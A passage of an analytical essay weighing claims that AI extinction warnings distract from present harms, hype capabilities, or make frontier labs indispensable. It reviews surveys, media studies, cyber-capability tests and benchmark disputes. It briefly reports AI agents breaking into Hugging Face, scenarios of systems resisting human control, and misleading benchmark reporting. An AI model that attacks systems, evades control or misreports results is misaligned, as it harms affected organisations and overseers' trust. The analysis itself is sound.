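They reject the second premise because attention isn't always zero-sum, but they concede that when work on present harms and work on extinction risk compete for the same engineers, one is delayed. For example, someone worried about present harms might prioritize cleaning racist and abusive text out of training data, which someone worried about extinction might consider useless.

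They conclude that the distraction claim is "largely unsupported", which doesn't mean it is false. They mostly show that something other than extinction warnings could explain each effect, and their case about corporate behaviour rests on a couple of anecdotes. Some of their evidence is also out of date, because President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. A critic could also drop the premises about hype and executives and still hold that meetings about superintelligence take up time that a minister would otherwise have spent on wrongful arrests.

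Calling this a distraction also implies that the minister spent the time badly, and whether that is true depends on how large the danger is. The philosopher Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, criticized *Nature*'s editorial on this ground. He argues that the more disastrous a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He cites the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals. NASA's management aimed for one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers estimated about one in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that might kill everybody.

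Price concludes that people who want to set the danger aside carry a heavier burden of proof than people who raise it, and he doubts that *Nature*'s editors had the expertise to meet that burden. One objection is that anyone could then demand attention by imagining a terrible enough outcome. Price accepts this in principle but thinks it is irrelevant to AI, because the probabilities researchers give are far from tiny. He is persuasive about when to take a danger seriously, but his principle is less helpful to an official who accepts that extinction risk and present harms are both serious and has to divide one budget between them.

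Whether extinction warnings draw attention away from present harms is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between what individuals worry about, what the news covers, what donors fund and what lawmakers do.

### What individuals worry about

The best evidence concerns individuals. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 participants in the United States. The second, in May, had 1,500 there and 1,500 in the United Kingdom, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Hoes and Gilardi recruited all the participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and balanced the samples for gender and political ideology.

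One group read five headlines, each with a short lead text, that presented AI as a catastrophic threat. A second group read five about AI's immediate effects on society, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not distort the comparison.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi later thought this "capability" question might mix up probability and severity, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The third study included all these questions.

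The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings. The p-value is the probability of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it for the number of hypotheses they tested. Researchers conventionally look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
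| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
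| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. In the first study, they also made people more worried about immediate harms, the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts, but the evidence for this effect was weaker in the third study. Participants in the third study thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them. Surprisingly, they rated the potential impact of the two about equally.

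Only one result favours the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The drop did not recur in the larger third study. The published figures imply that the true effect there was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a fall as large as the earlier one is unlikely. But the third study had no British participants, so it can't rule out a drop among British readers.

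Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a weaker claim than their paper's title makes. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the rationalist site LessWrong, was less careful, saying that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true".

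The experiments tested the effect of reading five headlines once, whereas the critics complain about years of repetition. Participants could also give every danger a high rating without having to choose between them. Hoes and Gilardi did ask participants in the first two studies to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but they based their conclusion about distraction on the ratings. The critics care most about the attention of editors, foundation officers and ministers, who have to choose which issues to cover, fund or act on. A member of the public could stay just as worried about biased software while the official responsible for it spent the week preparing for a summit on superintelligence.

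### News coverage and searches

News coverage discusses extinction less than the critics' complaints suggest. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), a content analysis of coverage from around the world, sorted articles by the kinds of risk they discussed, and an article could fall into several categories. Societal risks appeared in 50.6 per cent of articles, risks to legal rights in 32.9 per cent and existential risks in 7.24 per cent. Environmental risks, which Bender regularly says the industry wants people to ignore, appeared in 1.86 per cent, about a quarter as many as existential risks.

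Coverage also differs by outlets' politics. In the United States, right-leaning outlets put more emphasis than left-leaning ones on dangerous AI capabilities that might cause mass harm or extinction, according to *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The two groups gave misinformation nearly equal shares of their coverage of AI risks, 21.6 per cent in left-leaning outlets and 20.8 per cent in right-leaning ones. This suggests that some people who read about extinction get their news from outlets that might never have told them much about racial bias in software.

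These snapshots can't show that one subject pushed out another. AI news grew enormously after ChatGPT's release, so discrimination's share of coverage could have shrunk while the number of articles about it rose. To show displacement, a study would have to compare coverage in the same outlets before and after a burst of extinction warnings.

Swoboda and colleagues rely on data that Erich Grunewald collected in 2023. Grunewald worked in AI governance and felt closer to the safety camp than to the ethics camp. He compared Google searches before, during and after that spring's wave of warnings. Searches for Bender, Gebru, Whittaker and other AI ethics advocates held steady or rose, as did searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics". Several of these advocates also gained Twitter followers faster than before, with sudden jumps for Whittaker and Bender.

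Grunewald then tried to estimate how much of this the warnings had caused. In his model, when interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a quantity typically varies), searches for Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Most of the other effects were too small to tell apart from zero. He assumed that nothing except general interest in AI affects both sets of searches, but conceded that this is unrealistic and called the evidence weak.

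His data do suggest that the warnings made their critics better known, which makes sense because reporters covering the extinction statement needed someone to disagree with it. This publicity helps the critics only in part. Bender may get in a sentence about exploited workers when a journalist calls to ask about extinction, but the article is still about extinction.

Talk of AI extinction had died down by March 2026, when the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's episode *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) discussed why. People had moved on to using AI for work, school and children's parties. If extinction warnings had been suppressing concern about present harms, that concern should have grown somewhat once the warnings died down. The episode's notes describe people getting used to the technology, but don't mention any increase in concern for those it harms.

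### Research money

Grunewald also looked at grants. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, after the wave of warnings, it gave the league $1.33 million over three years. The foundation's support for DAIR, Gebru's institute, went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two years. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on present harms.

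Foundations take months to approve a grant, so money awarded in August 2023 is weak evidence of how they reacted to events in May. Later pledges are better evidence. In October 2025 a coalition of ten foundations, again including Ford and MacArthur, announced a fund called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. But the fund covers areas from education to the arts, and not all of the money will go to the harms on the critics' list.

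Private donors of this kind overlapped little with the effective altruists who funded AI safety. Money that Bankman-Fried gave for a safety workshop would not otherwise have gone to DAIR, so AI safety could receive much more funding than AI ethics without taking any from it, though the imbalance that Gebru complained about would remain.

The number of researchers is harder to increase than the amount of funding. A doctoral student who chooses AI safety because scholarships are available might otherwise have studied discrimination, and grant totals would not show that loss. Governments often fund both kinds of work from the same budget, so public institutions are a better place than philanthropy to look for evidence that one displaces the other.

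### The visibility gap

Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) make the fullest academic case that extinction warnings draw institutions' attention away from present harms, in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*. Most of them worked at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research. They reviewed 167 papers and sorted the dangers into 14 categories, affecting individuals, society or the natural world. They found plenty of evidence of discrimination, toxic output, privacy breaches and extraction of labour and natural resources.

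They argue that little of it reached the most prominent governance initiatives, such as the British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 and the Hiroshima process, the G7's discussions of rules for advanced AI. They say that technical talk about "safety" and speculative catastrophes dominated both, while the communities that AI harms most had few representatives. They call the result a "visibility gap" between real consequences and speculative risks.

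This version of the distraction claim can be true even if the public isn't distracted, as long as the agenda has a fixed number of places and the guest list favours people who worry about one kind of danger. The evidence for it is incomplete, because Domínguez Hernández and colleagues counted papers about harms but did not count what delegates discussed or compare it with earlier meetings.

The summit's programme partly supports the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects close to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues defend this focus by comparing the event to climate summits, where nobody expects delegates to spend much time on habitat loss. Their defence is reasonable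 if national governments then deal with bias and misinformation.

Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute said in 2023 that the pause letter's focus on hypothetical risks "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now". She was concerned about the dominance of companies like Google and Microsoft, and about exaggerated claims for their products. Enforcement is a good place to look for this effect, because an agency can neglect a law that is still in force. The US Federal Trade Commission had warned companies about exaggerated claims a month before her comment. In September 2024, well after the extinction statement, it brought five cases over deceptive uses and promises of AI.

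Britain is a better example for the critics, because a public body there did drop a present harm in favour of more dramatic ones. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute, founded at the time of the summit, as the AI Security Institute. The government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on the most serious dangers, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and commit crimes.

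But the government presented the change as a matter of national security and crime, and most of the dangers it named fall well short of extinction. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* describes a CNN interview in which Gebru herself said that geopolitical rivalry, as well as talk of hypothetical machines, had pushed discrimination and opaque decisions into the background. She may be right about both, but it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from talk of extinction, because governments have other reasons to think about AI as a weapon.

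*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fear of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms captures what AI may do in poorer countries. It mentions Kenya, where misinformation was a serious problem before large language models existed. A summit that discussed the concerns of American and European critics instead of superintelligence might still overlook those of Kenyans.

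### Europe's delay and California's law

Two laws from the summer of 2026 seem to offer conflicting evidence. Changes to the European Union's AI Act that took effect on 27 July postponed its duties for "high-risk" systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). In September, while Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay were getting heavy news coverage, California banned employers from leaving firing decisions entirely to AI, according to CBS News's *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* (2026).

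#### The European delay

The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems are the part of the law closest to the critics' concerns. They cover software that screens job applicants, scores borrowers, marks exams or helps the police, and they require developers to check their data, keep records and let a person overrule the software. The earlier of the new dates applies to these systems, and the later one to AI in products the EU already regulates, such as medical devices. Most of the rules had been due to start on 2 August 2026, six days after the delay took effect.

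Meanwhile, the Act's duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025. Companies that build the most capable ones must assess "systemic" risks, which include losing control of a model. Europe's rules on the dangers that frontier labs talk about therefore took effect before its rules on biased hiring software, as someone who believes in a visibility gap would predict.

The history of the Act suggests other causes. European negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, months after the pause letter and the extinction statement, and they kept the high-risk duties while adding rules for general-purpose models. The first large wave of warnings therefore seems to have widened the law. The European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, during the lull in extinction talk, eight months before the frontier lab employees published *Pacing the Frontier*.

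The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards on how companies should comply were not ready. European standards bodies were writing those, while the Commission's AI Office oversaw a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, which it published in July 2025. The office's staff might have sped up the standards if they had not been busy with the code, but the standards were late mainly because the bodies writing them were slow.

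Industry also lobbied for the delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause on the Act's main duties to protect competitiveness. They wanted the rules for general-purpose models postponed too, so they were hardly using one danger to draw attention away from the other. European companies have complained about the cost of regulation for decades, so talk of superintelligence isn't needed to explain their request. *Nature*'s editors had argued that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations, and a defender of the distraction claim could still say that this race made Europe nervous about regulating.

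The same changes to the AI Act also ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. Lawmakers could evidently still act on a present harm when it was vivid enough and few respectable companies wanted to defend it.

#### The Californian law

California's ban shows that a state can legislate on a present harm while extinction dominates the headlines. It is weaker evidence about whether the headlines had any effect, because the legislative calendar partly determined the timing. In even-numbered years, California's legislature must pass its bills by the end of August, and the governor has until the end of September to sign them. Legislators had therefore passed the ban before Coxon resigned on 8 September, and only Newsom's signature came during the weeks of alarm.

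Decisions from the previous year seem to support the distraction claim more. In the autumn of 2025 Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risks from the most capable models, and two weeks later he vetoed a bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. But Newsom objected that the workers' bill was too broad, and the law on catastrophic risks was a milder successor to the one he had vetoed in 2024. In both cases he rejected a stricter bill that business opposed and later signed a measure on the same subject.

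Labour unions campaigned for the workers' bill both before and after the veto. A union with members in every district can get a politician's attention without news coverage. People whom a fraud-detection program has wrongly cut off from benefits usually have no such organisation, so news coverage may matter more for them. California's law is therefore weak evidence about the harms that are easiest to overlook.

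### Have the neglected harms changed?

The journalist Kelsey Piper has replied that the harms critics call neglected keep changing. Critics once complained that extinction talk distracted from algorithmic bias, but the present dangers now include swarms of AI agents and autonomous weapons. This weakens the distraction claim, because people who warned about extinction had worried about both for years. The attack on Hugging Face, which Amodei cited, was a present harm, and warnings about uncontrollable machines draw attention to cases like it.

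Piper's point fits the public debate better than it fits the critics. Whittaker was organising against military AI at Google in 2018, so her concern about weapons is not new. Bender still talked about the environment and exploited labour in May 2026, and Gebru still named algorithmic discrimination in her CNN interview. But some newer harms resemble the early stages of an extinction scenario, and these attract attention from safety researchers, governments and the press more or less automatically.

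The older harms don't have that advantage, and the examples of neglect mostly involve them. The British institute dropped bias from its work but kept cyberattacks, and environmental damage barely appears in news about AI. A program that unfairly rejects job applicants doesn't fit a story about machines escaping human control, and the European rules meant to catch such programs have been delayed until the end of 2027.

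## Do extinction warnings make AI seem more capable than it is?

Stories about machines that escape human control may also mislead people about what AI can do. According to the inflation claim, when staff say that their company's product could end humanity, they make it sound powerful and lead the public, the press and investors to overestimate it.

### Criti-hype

Lee Vinsel coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He was annoyed less with companies than with academics and journalists who believed a start-up's promises and then described how terrible it would be if those promises came true. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* connects the word to an example from Cory Doctorow. Mark Zuckerberg has long told investors that Meta's technology is astonishingly good at making people buy things, which Doctorow mocks as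 a mind-control ray. A critic who accuses Meta of controlling minds accepts Zuckerberg's pitch and repeats it disapprovingly, without asking, as a sceptic would, whether the advertisements work that well.

Vinsel returned to the subject in a 2024 essay, which NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is* summarises. He complained that progressive academics who criticise the harms of technology often study whatever is newest and most hyped, before it has hurt anyone. Gebru and Bender would agree with the advice to start with existing harms, but he was addressing people in fields much like theirs.

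By 2026, writers were mostly using "criti-hype" against people inside the industry. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the British campaign group Pull the Plug, defines it as exaggerated self-criticism that promotes the power of technology. Vinsel had accused outside critics, who knew only what companies told them. An employee of a frontier lab has seen the models at work, and so is better informed than those critics but also less independent.

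Richard Seymour applied the word to Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He accepts that both men believe what they say. But in his view, people who warn that their products could wipe out humanity are also saying that their work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. The danger also gives them a reason to carry on, much as Anthropic has used it to justify its own existence. Seymour also denies that a language model can have goals of its own, but his argument about selling doesn't depend on that claim.

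The Canadian technology critic Paris Marx published a similar argument on the same day in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026), writing that stories of rogue agents and coming disaster generate press coverage and impress potential investors. Michael Serazio, a professor of communication at Boston College, wrote in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that a warning can be "*both* alarmist and advertising" and that it helps to sell AI whether or not the speaker intends it to.

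### From warning to sale

The argument starts from the premise that anyone who takes an extinction warning seriously has to believe that AI can plan, deceive or hack on an enormous scale, or soon will. But Coxon and Hubinger were talking about future systems, and both played down the danger from present ones. A listener would have to miss this distinction to overestimate the chatbots on sale today.

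Some warnings also assume much less capable AI. Swoboda and colleagues cite research on how language models and biological design tools could help someone make a biological weapon. In that scenario, a person already has the intent to do harm and a laboratory, and the software only has to provide useful help.

The press then repeats the warning, often without its qualifications. Jones complains that journalists passed on round numbers, such as a 10 per cent chance of extinction, and seldom asked for evidence. Such numbers spread easily because they fit in a headline. The Korea Times credited Hubinger's estimate to Anthropic, which made his personal guess look like the company's finding.

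Finally, buyers and investors take the danger as proof of value, since an AI that can end civilisation can presumably also do routine office work. Serazio reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could kill everyone.

Danger doesn't usually help sell a product. A risk of explosion doesn't make a car more appealing, because it has nothing to do with why people want cars. AI is different because the danger described in extinction warnings comes partly from competence, which customers want, but it also comes from disobedience, which they don't. A company deciding whether to give an AI agent access to its payroll system could well take the warnings as a reason to refuse.

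Investors have more reason to respond as Serazio expects, because they are paying for what a company might sell in ten years, and a warning about future machines bears directly on that. But an investor who believed the whole warning would also have to consider that extinction would end any returns.

Serazio's own research suggests that the companies don't think fear attracts consumers. He studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found that they promoted efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. They made AI seem helpful and familiar by advertising help with organising a book club, writing a child's fan letter or preparing a eulogy. The companies may present AI differently to investors.

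Repeated warnings may now be having the opposite effect to the one the critics describe, by making some people trust the industry's claims less. Jones thinks that people who have heard one false alarm after another no longer know what to believe, and have begun to suspect that the next warning is only meant to promote a stock market flotation. He regrets this because he thinks that AI-assisted bioweapons and attacks on infrastructure are serious risks.

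### Do the warnings change what people think or pay?

No one seems to have published an experiment testing whether extinction warnings raise people's estimates of what AI can do for them, or a market study testing whether the warnings make investors pay more. Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the rise in hype and investment. The closest studies each measure something slightly different.

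The extinction headlines in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing existential harm. If the headlines were wrong, they inflated people's view of AI in this narrow sense. But people may only have been more willing to agree that AI could cause a catastrophe because they had just read that it could. The result doesn't show that they would trust AI with tasks like drafting a contract or preparing a tax return.

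More intensive exposure to extinction warnings appears to change newcomers' views considerably. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed people at a Harvard event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. They matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Of those who had known little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it, while 20 per cent of self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. Afterwards, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70 per cent.

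These people had chosen to attend, and one of the researchers was promoting his own thesis. The survey also covered only the risk from AI, not its abilities or price. If professional investors resemble the experts more than the newcomers, a warning might not impress them much.

UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* describes an experiment with 2,440 American adults that touched on capability. Those who read about the rapid development of AI models predicted that automation would come somewhat sooner, but their economic outlook and policy preferences hardly changed. The text was about progress, though, and a warning of extinction might affect readers differently.

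Research on metaphors gives some reason to think that extinction warnings would make AI seem more capable than it is. *From tools to thieves* (2025), a study of the comparisons that members of the public use for AI, found that people trusted and adopted AI more readily when they saw it as warm and human-like. It recommends calling AI a "tool" rather than a "genie" or a "god". An extinction warning describes something as powerful as a god and not at all warm, so it could raise people's opinion of AI's power while making them less willing to use it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on human-like descriptions of AI, says that such descriptions may make hypothetical minds seem vivid, but that their role in causing people's fears still needs study.

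#### Share prices

*Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (Shen, 2026) is the most relevant market study. Shen collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles about AI risk from 2016 to 2025, a period in which such articles grew from 0.31 per cent of the newspaper's output to 7.70 per cent. Shen used a program that finds recurring topics in text, matched the topics to seven kinds of AI risk, and tested whether shares more sensitive to news about one kind earned different returns.

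Only misinformation showed a reliable effect. Buying the most sensitive shares and selling the least sensitive ones earned 0.49 to 0.57 per cent a month more than standard models of risk predict. Even this effect may have little to do with misinformation, because the biggest peaks in that category came from news about AI policy, such as the passage of the EU's AI Act. The category for unsafe and failing AI systems, which would include a machine beyond human control, produced no usable measure. Shen's results therefore don't show how investors respond to extinction warnings.

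A study of single days would face other difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic were not yet publicly traded when the warnings of 2023 and September 2026 appeared, so researchers would have to look at the shares of their investors and suppliers, which move for many reasons. Nvidia's market value passed $1 trillion for the first time on 30 May 2023, the day of the extinction statement, but its shares had already jumped by about a quarter the week before, after the company forecast record sales.

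Investors sometimes react to a frontier lab's claims about its models before outsiders have had time to check them. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that shares in gene-editing companies fell shortly after Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system. But Anthropic was promoting a discovery, not warning of extinction, so this example doesn't show whether such warnings make AI seem more capable. To test that, an experimenter could show fund managers or corporate buyers the same product, give half of them an extinction warning from its maker as well, and ask them all what the product can do and what they would pay for it.

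### Are the companies' claims false?

Even if warnings raise people's opinion of AI, the higher opinion could be correct. The inflation claim is true only if AI is also less capable than the companies say, which outsiders can sometimes check. They have scrutinized three company claims from 2026. Anthropic's statement about Claude Mythos Preview was both a warning and a boast, while the other two were only boasts.

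#### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced this model on 7 April 2026 but kept it off general sale because it could be used to attack other people's computers. The company claimed "a leap" in the model's ability to find software flaws and work out how to exploit them. It gave selected organisations access, along with up to $100 million in credits, so that they could repair their software first. The announcement looked like a clear example of criti-hype, since Anthropic was saying that its own product was too dangerous to sell.

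Britain's AI Security Institute tested the model that month. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a success rate of 73 per cent on expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

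The simulated networks were easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended system. The model also failed to take over Cooling Tower, a second network that includes industrial equipment.

In May the institute tested a newer version, which took over The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). According to the research group Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this version since April. The first outside test therefore seems to have understated the product's capabilities.

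Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, mostly of skill at exploiting flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. Some of the scores came from the labs, so this check was not fully independent.

Epoch was less sure about the other skill, finding flaws. Twenty-one organisations together recorded 142 per cent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262 per cent more in May. But Anthropic's credits had paid for much extra searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, used Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Their leader saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools.

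Epoch concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype". Critics can fairly say that part of Anthropic's claim remains unproven, but the part outsiders could measure has held up well.

#### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and announced that it had scored 99.9 per cent on a test called ARC-AGI-3. On the same day ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, published that score alongside another of 62.7 per cent.

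ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. A player has to explore, work out the goal and plan a route to it, and people can solve all of the games. A model can't play without a harness, the software that passes it information and manages what it remembers. ARC Prize used two harnesses, described in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The standard harness gives every company's models the same plain interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it saves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long conversations.

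ARC Prize ran both at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better at the lowest setting with the adapter than at the highest setting with the standard harness. Both headline scores are real. The standard harness is better for comparing companies because all their models play under the same conditions, while the adapter shows what a customer could get by using OpenAI's tools.

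The exaggeration arose when people compared scores from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how news coverage compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored on the standard harness. TNW admits making the same mistake in its own launch coverage. The critics are right that the press can inflate a company's claim by leaving out its conditions, but the fair comparison, 62.7 per cent with 7.8, is still an eightfold improvement.

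The test result was similarly treated as a measure of intelligence in general. OpenAI's launch page quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize saying that Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", and readers can easily overlook the words "on the benchmark". ARC Prize called the result meaningful progress but said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI's other figures deserve some suspicion too. TNW reports that *Fortune* compared archived copies of the launch page and found five changed results. Astra's listed rate of invented facts went from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and back again. Two Stanford researchers described rerunning tests until the number improves as "benchmaxxing", though another specialist said that scores routinely shift in the hours before a launch. The testing firm Artificial Analysis initially gave Astra the same overall score as the model it replaced.

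#### Anthropic's enzymes

Later that month Anthropic said that its AI had taken the first steps of a biological discovery "on its own". Its scientists had asked Claude to search DNA databases for new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. One of them found an unusual enzyme gene next to a repeating pattern of DNA in viruses that infect bacteria. Amodei wrote that this genetic system might be a new mechanism for editing genes.

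The most serious challenge came from Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen. He says in *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The Irish Times, 2026, first published by the *New York Times*) that he had been studying the same enzymes for four years. He had also shown Claude drafts of his dissertation and of a paper about them. Another scientist confirmed that many people in the field knew of his work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication and had not trained Claude on conversations with users.

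Mestre admits that he can't be sure the company used his work. He had already found the enzymes, but Anthropic could have been unaware of that because he had not published his findings. If the agents found them without his help, they did in less than a day what might take an experienced scientist weeks or months, which is impressive even though he was first. It is much less impressive if they learned from his drafts. Outsiders would need to see the exact prompts and the agents' reasoning to tell which happened.

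The practical value is also uncertain. Anthropic's scientists don't know what the system does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who found the results interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing. Some coverage was more generous. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026), in *Smithsonian* magazine, noted that the system's function was unknown, but ran under a summary calling the work a major advance because the AI had made the discovery "mostly on its own".

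This is the critics' best case of the three, but it has nothing to do with extinction. Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview held up better under outside checks than its good news about enzymes did. If companies exaggerated mainly by talking about danger, one would expect the opposite. Three cases can't establish a pattern, though, and the Mythos warning was about a model that outsiders could test, unlike the superintelligence that Coxon and Hubinger fear, which nobody can test.

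### What test scores say about extinction

Even if all the companies' test scores were accurate, they wouldn't show that AI could kill everyone. In the scenario that worries safety researchers most, a system pursues its own goals against human resistance. Swoboda and colleagues write that it would need abilities such as strategic planning, persuasion, finding unknown weaknesses in complex systems, and anticipating people's attempts to stop it. ARC-AGI-3 measures planning in small games with fixed rules and no opponent. The AI Security Institute told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, so the results are weak evidence about whether a model would choose to attack or could keep going once people fought back.

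Low scores would not be very reassuring either, because a failed test shows only what one version of a model couldn't do with a certain budget and harness. A tester who saw only Astra's 17.5 per cent, at low effort with the standard harness, would have badly underestimated it. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the institute's limit on how much text it could process, and Cooling Tower went from unsolved to solved within a month.

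An unreliable system can also be dangerous. A success rate of 3 in 10 would be unacceptable for payroll software, but a hacker who fails to take over a network can try again. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the Irish technology site TechCentral.ie blamed the companies' "absolutely appalling information security" and saw no sign of a malign intelligence. Poor security helps explain why an attack succeeds, but the site itself describes it as routine throughout the industry, so a model that can defeat only badly protected systems would have plenty of targets.

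Scores like these are an even poorer guide to whether AI could help someone make a biological weapon. The AI would need to give useful advice at the points where a would-be attacker gets stuck, some of which come up only in the laboratory, but it wouldn't need goals of its own or the ability to play unfamiliar games. Researchers can test a model's knowledge of biology and watch volunteers attempt harmless versions of the work, but they can't let anyone finish the weapon to see whether the advice was good enough.

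## Do extinction warnings make the leading firms indispensable to regulation?

If outsiders struggle to test how dangerous a model is, its developers are the obvious people to ask. According to the indispensability claim, extinction warnings make them look like the only people worth asking. Regulators have no accident records to learn from when a danger has never struck. If the danger also arises inside a few secret systems, only their developers seem able to judge it. Officials then defer to the developers and come to see existing laws as out of date.

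Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, argued on American television in May 2023 that the companies should set the boundaries because "there's no one in the government that can get it right", as The Nation quoted him. On 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei's essay appeared, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, similarly told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" to write rules for AI than the people developing it. According to Common Dreams' *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed Is Letting Billionaire Tech*, the Democratic congressman Ted Lieu replied that by this reasoning Congress could never pass laws on medicine, energy or aeroplanes. He added that members don't need a computer science degree to see that companies should be able to switch off an agent that goes rogue.

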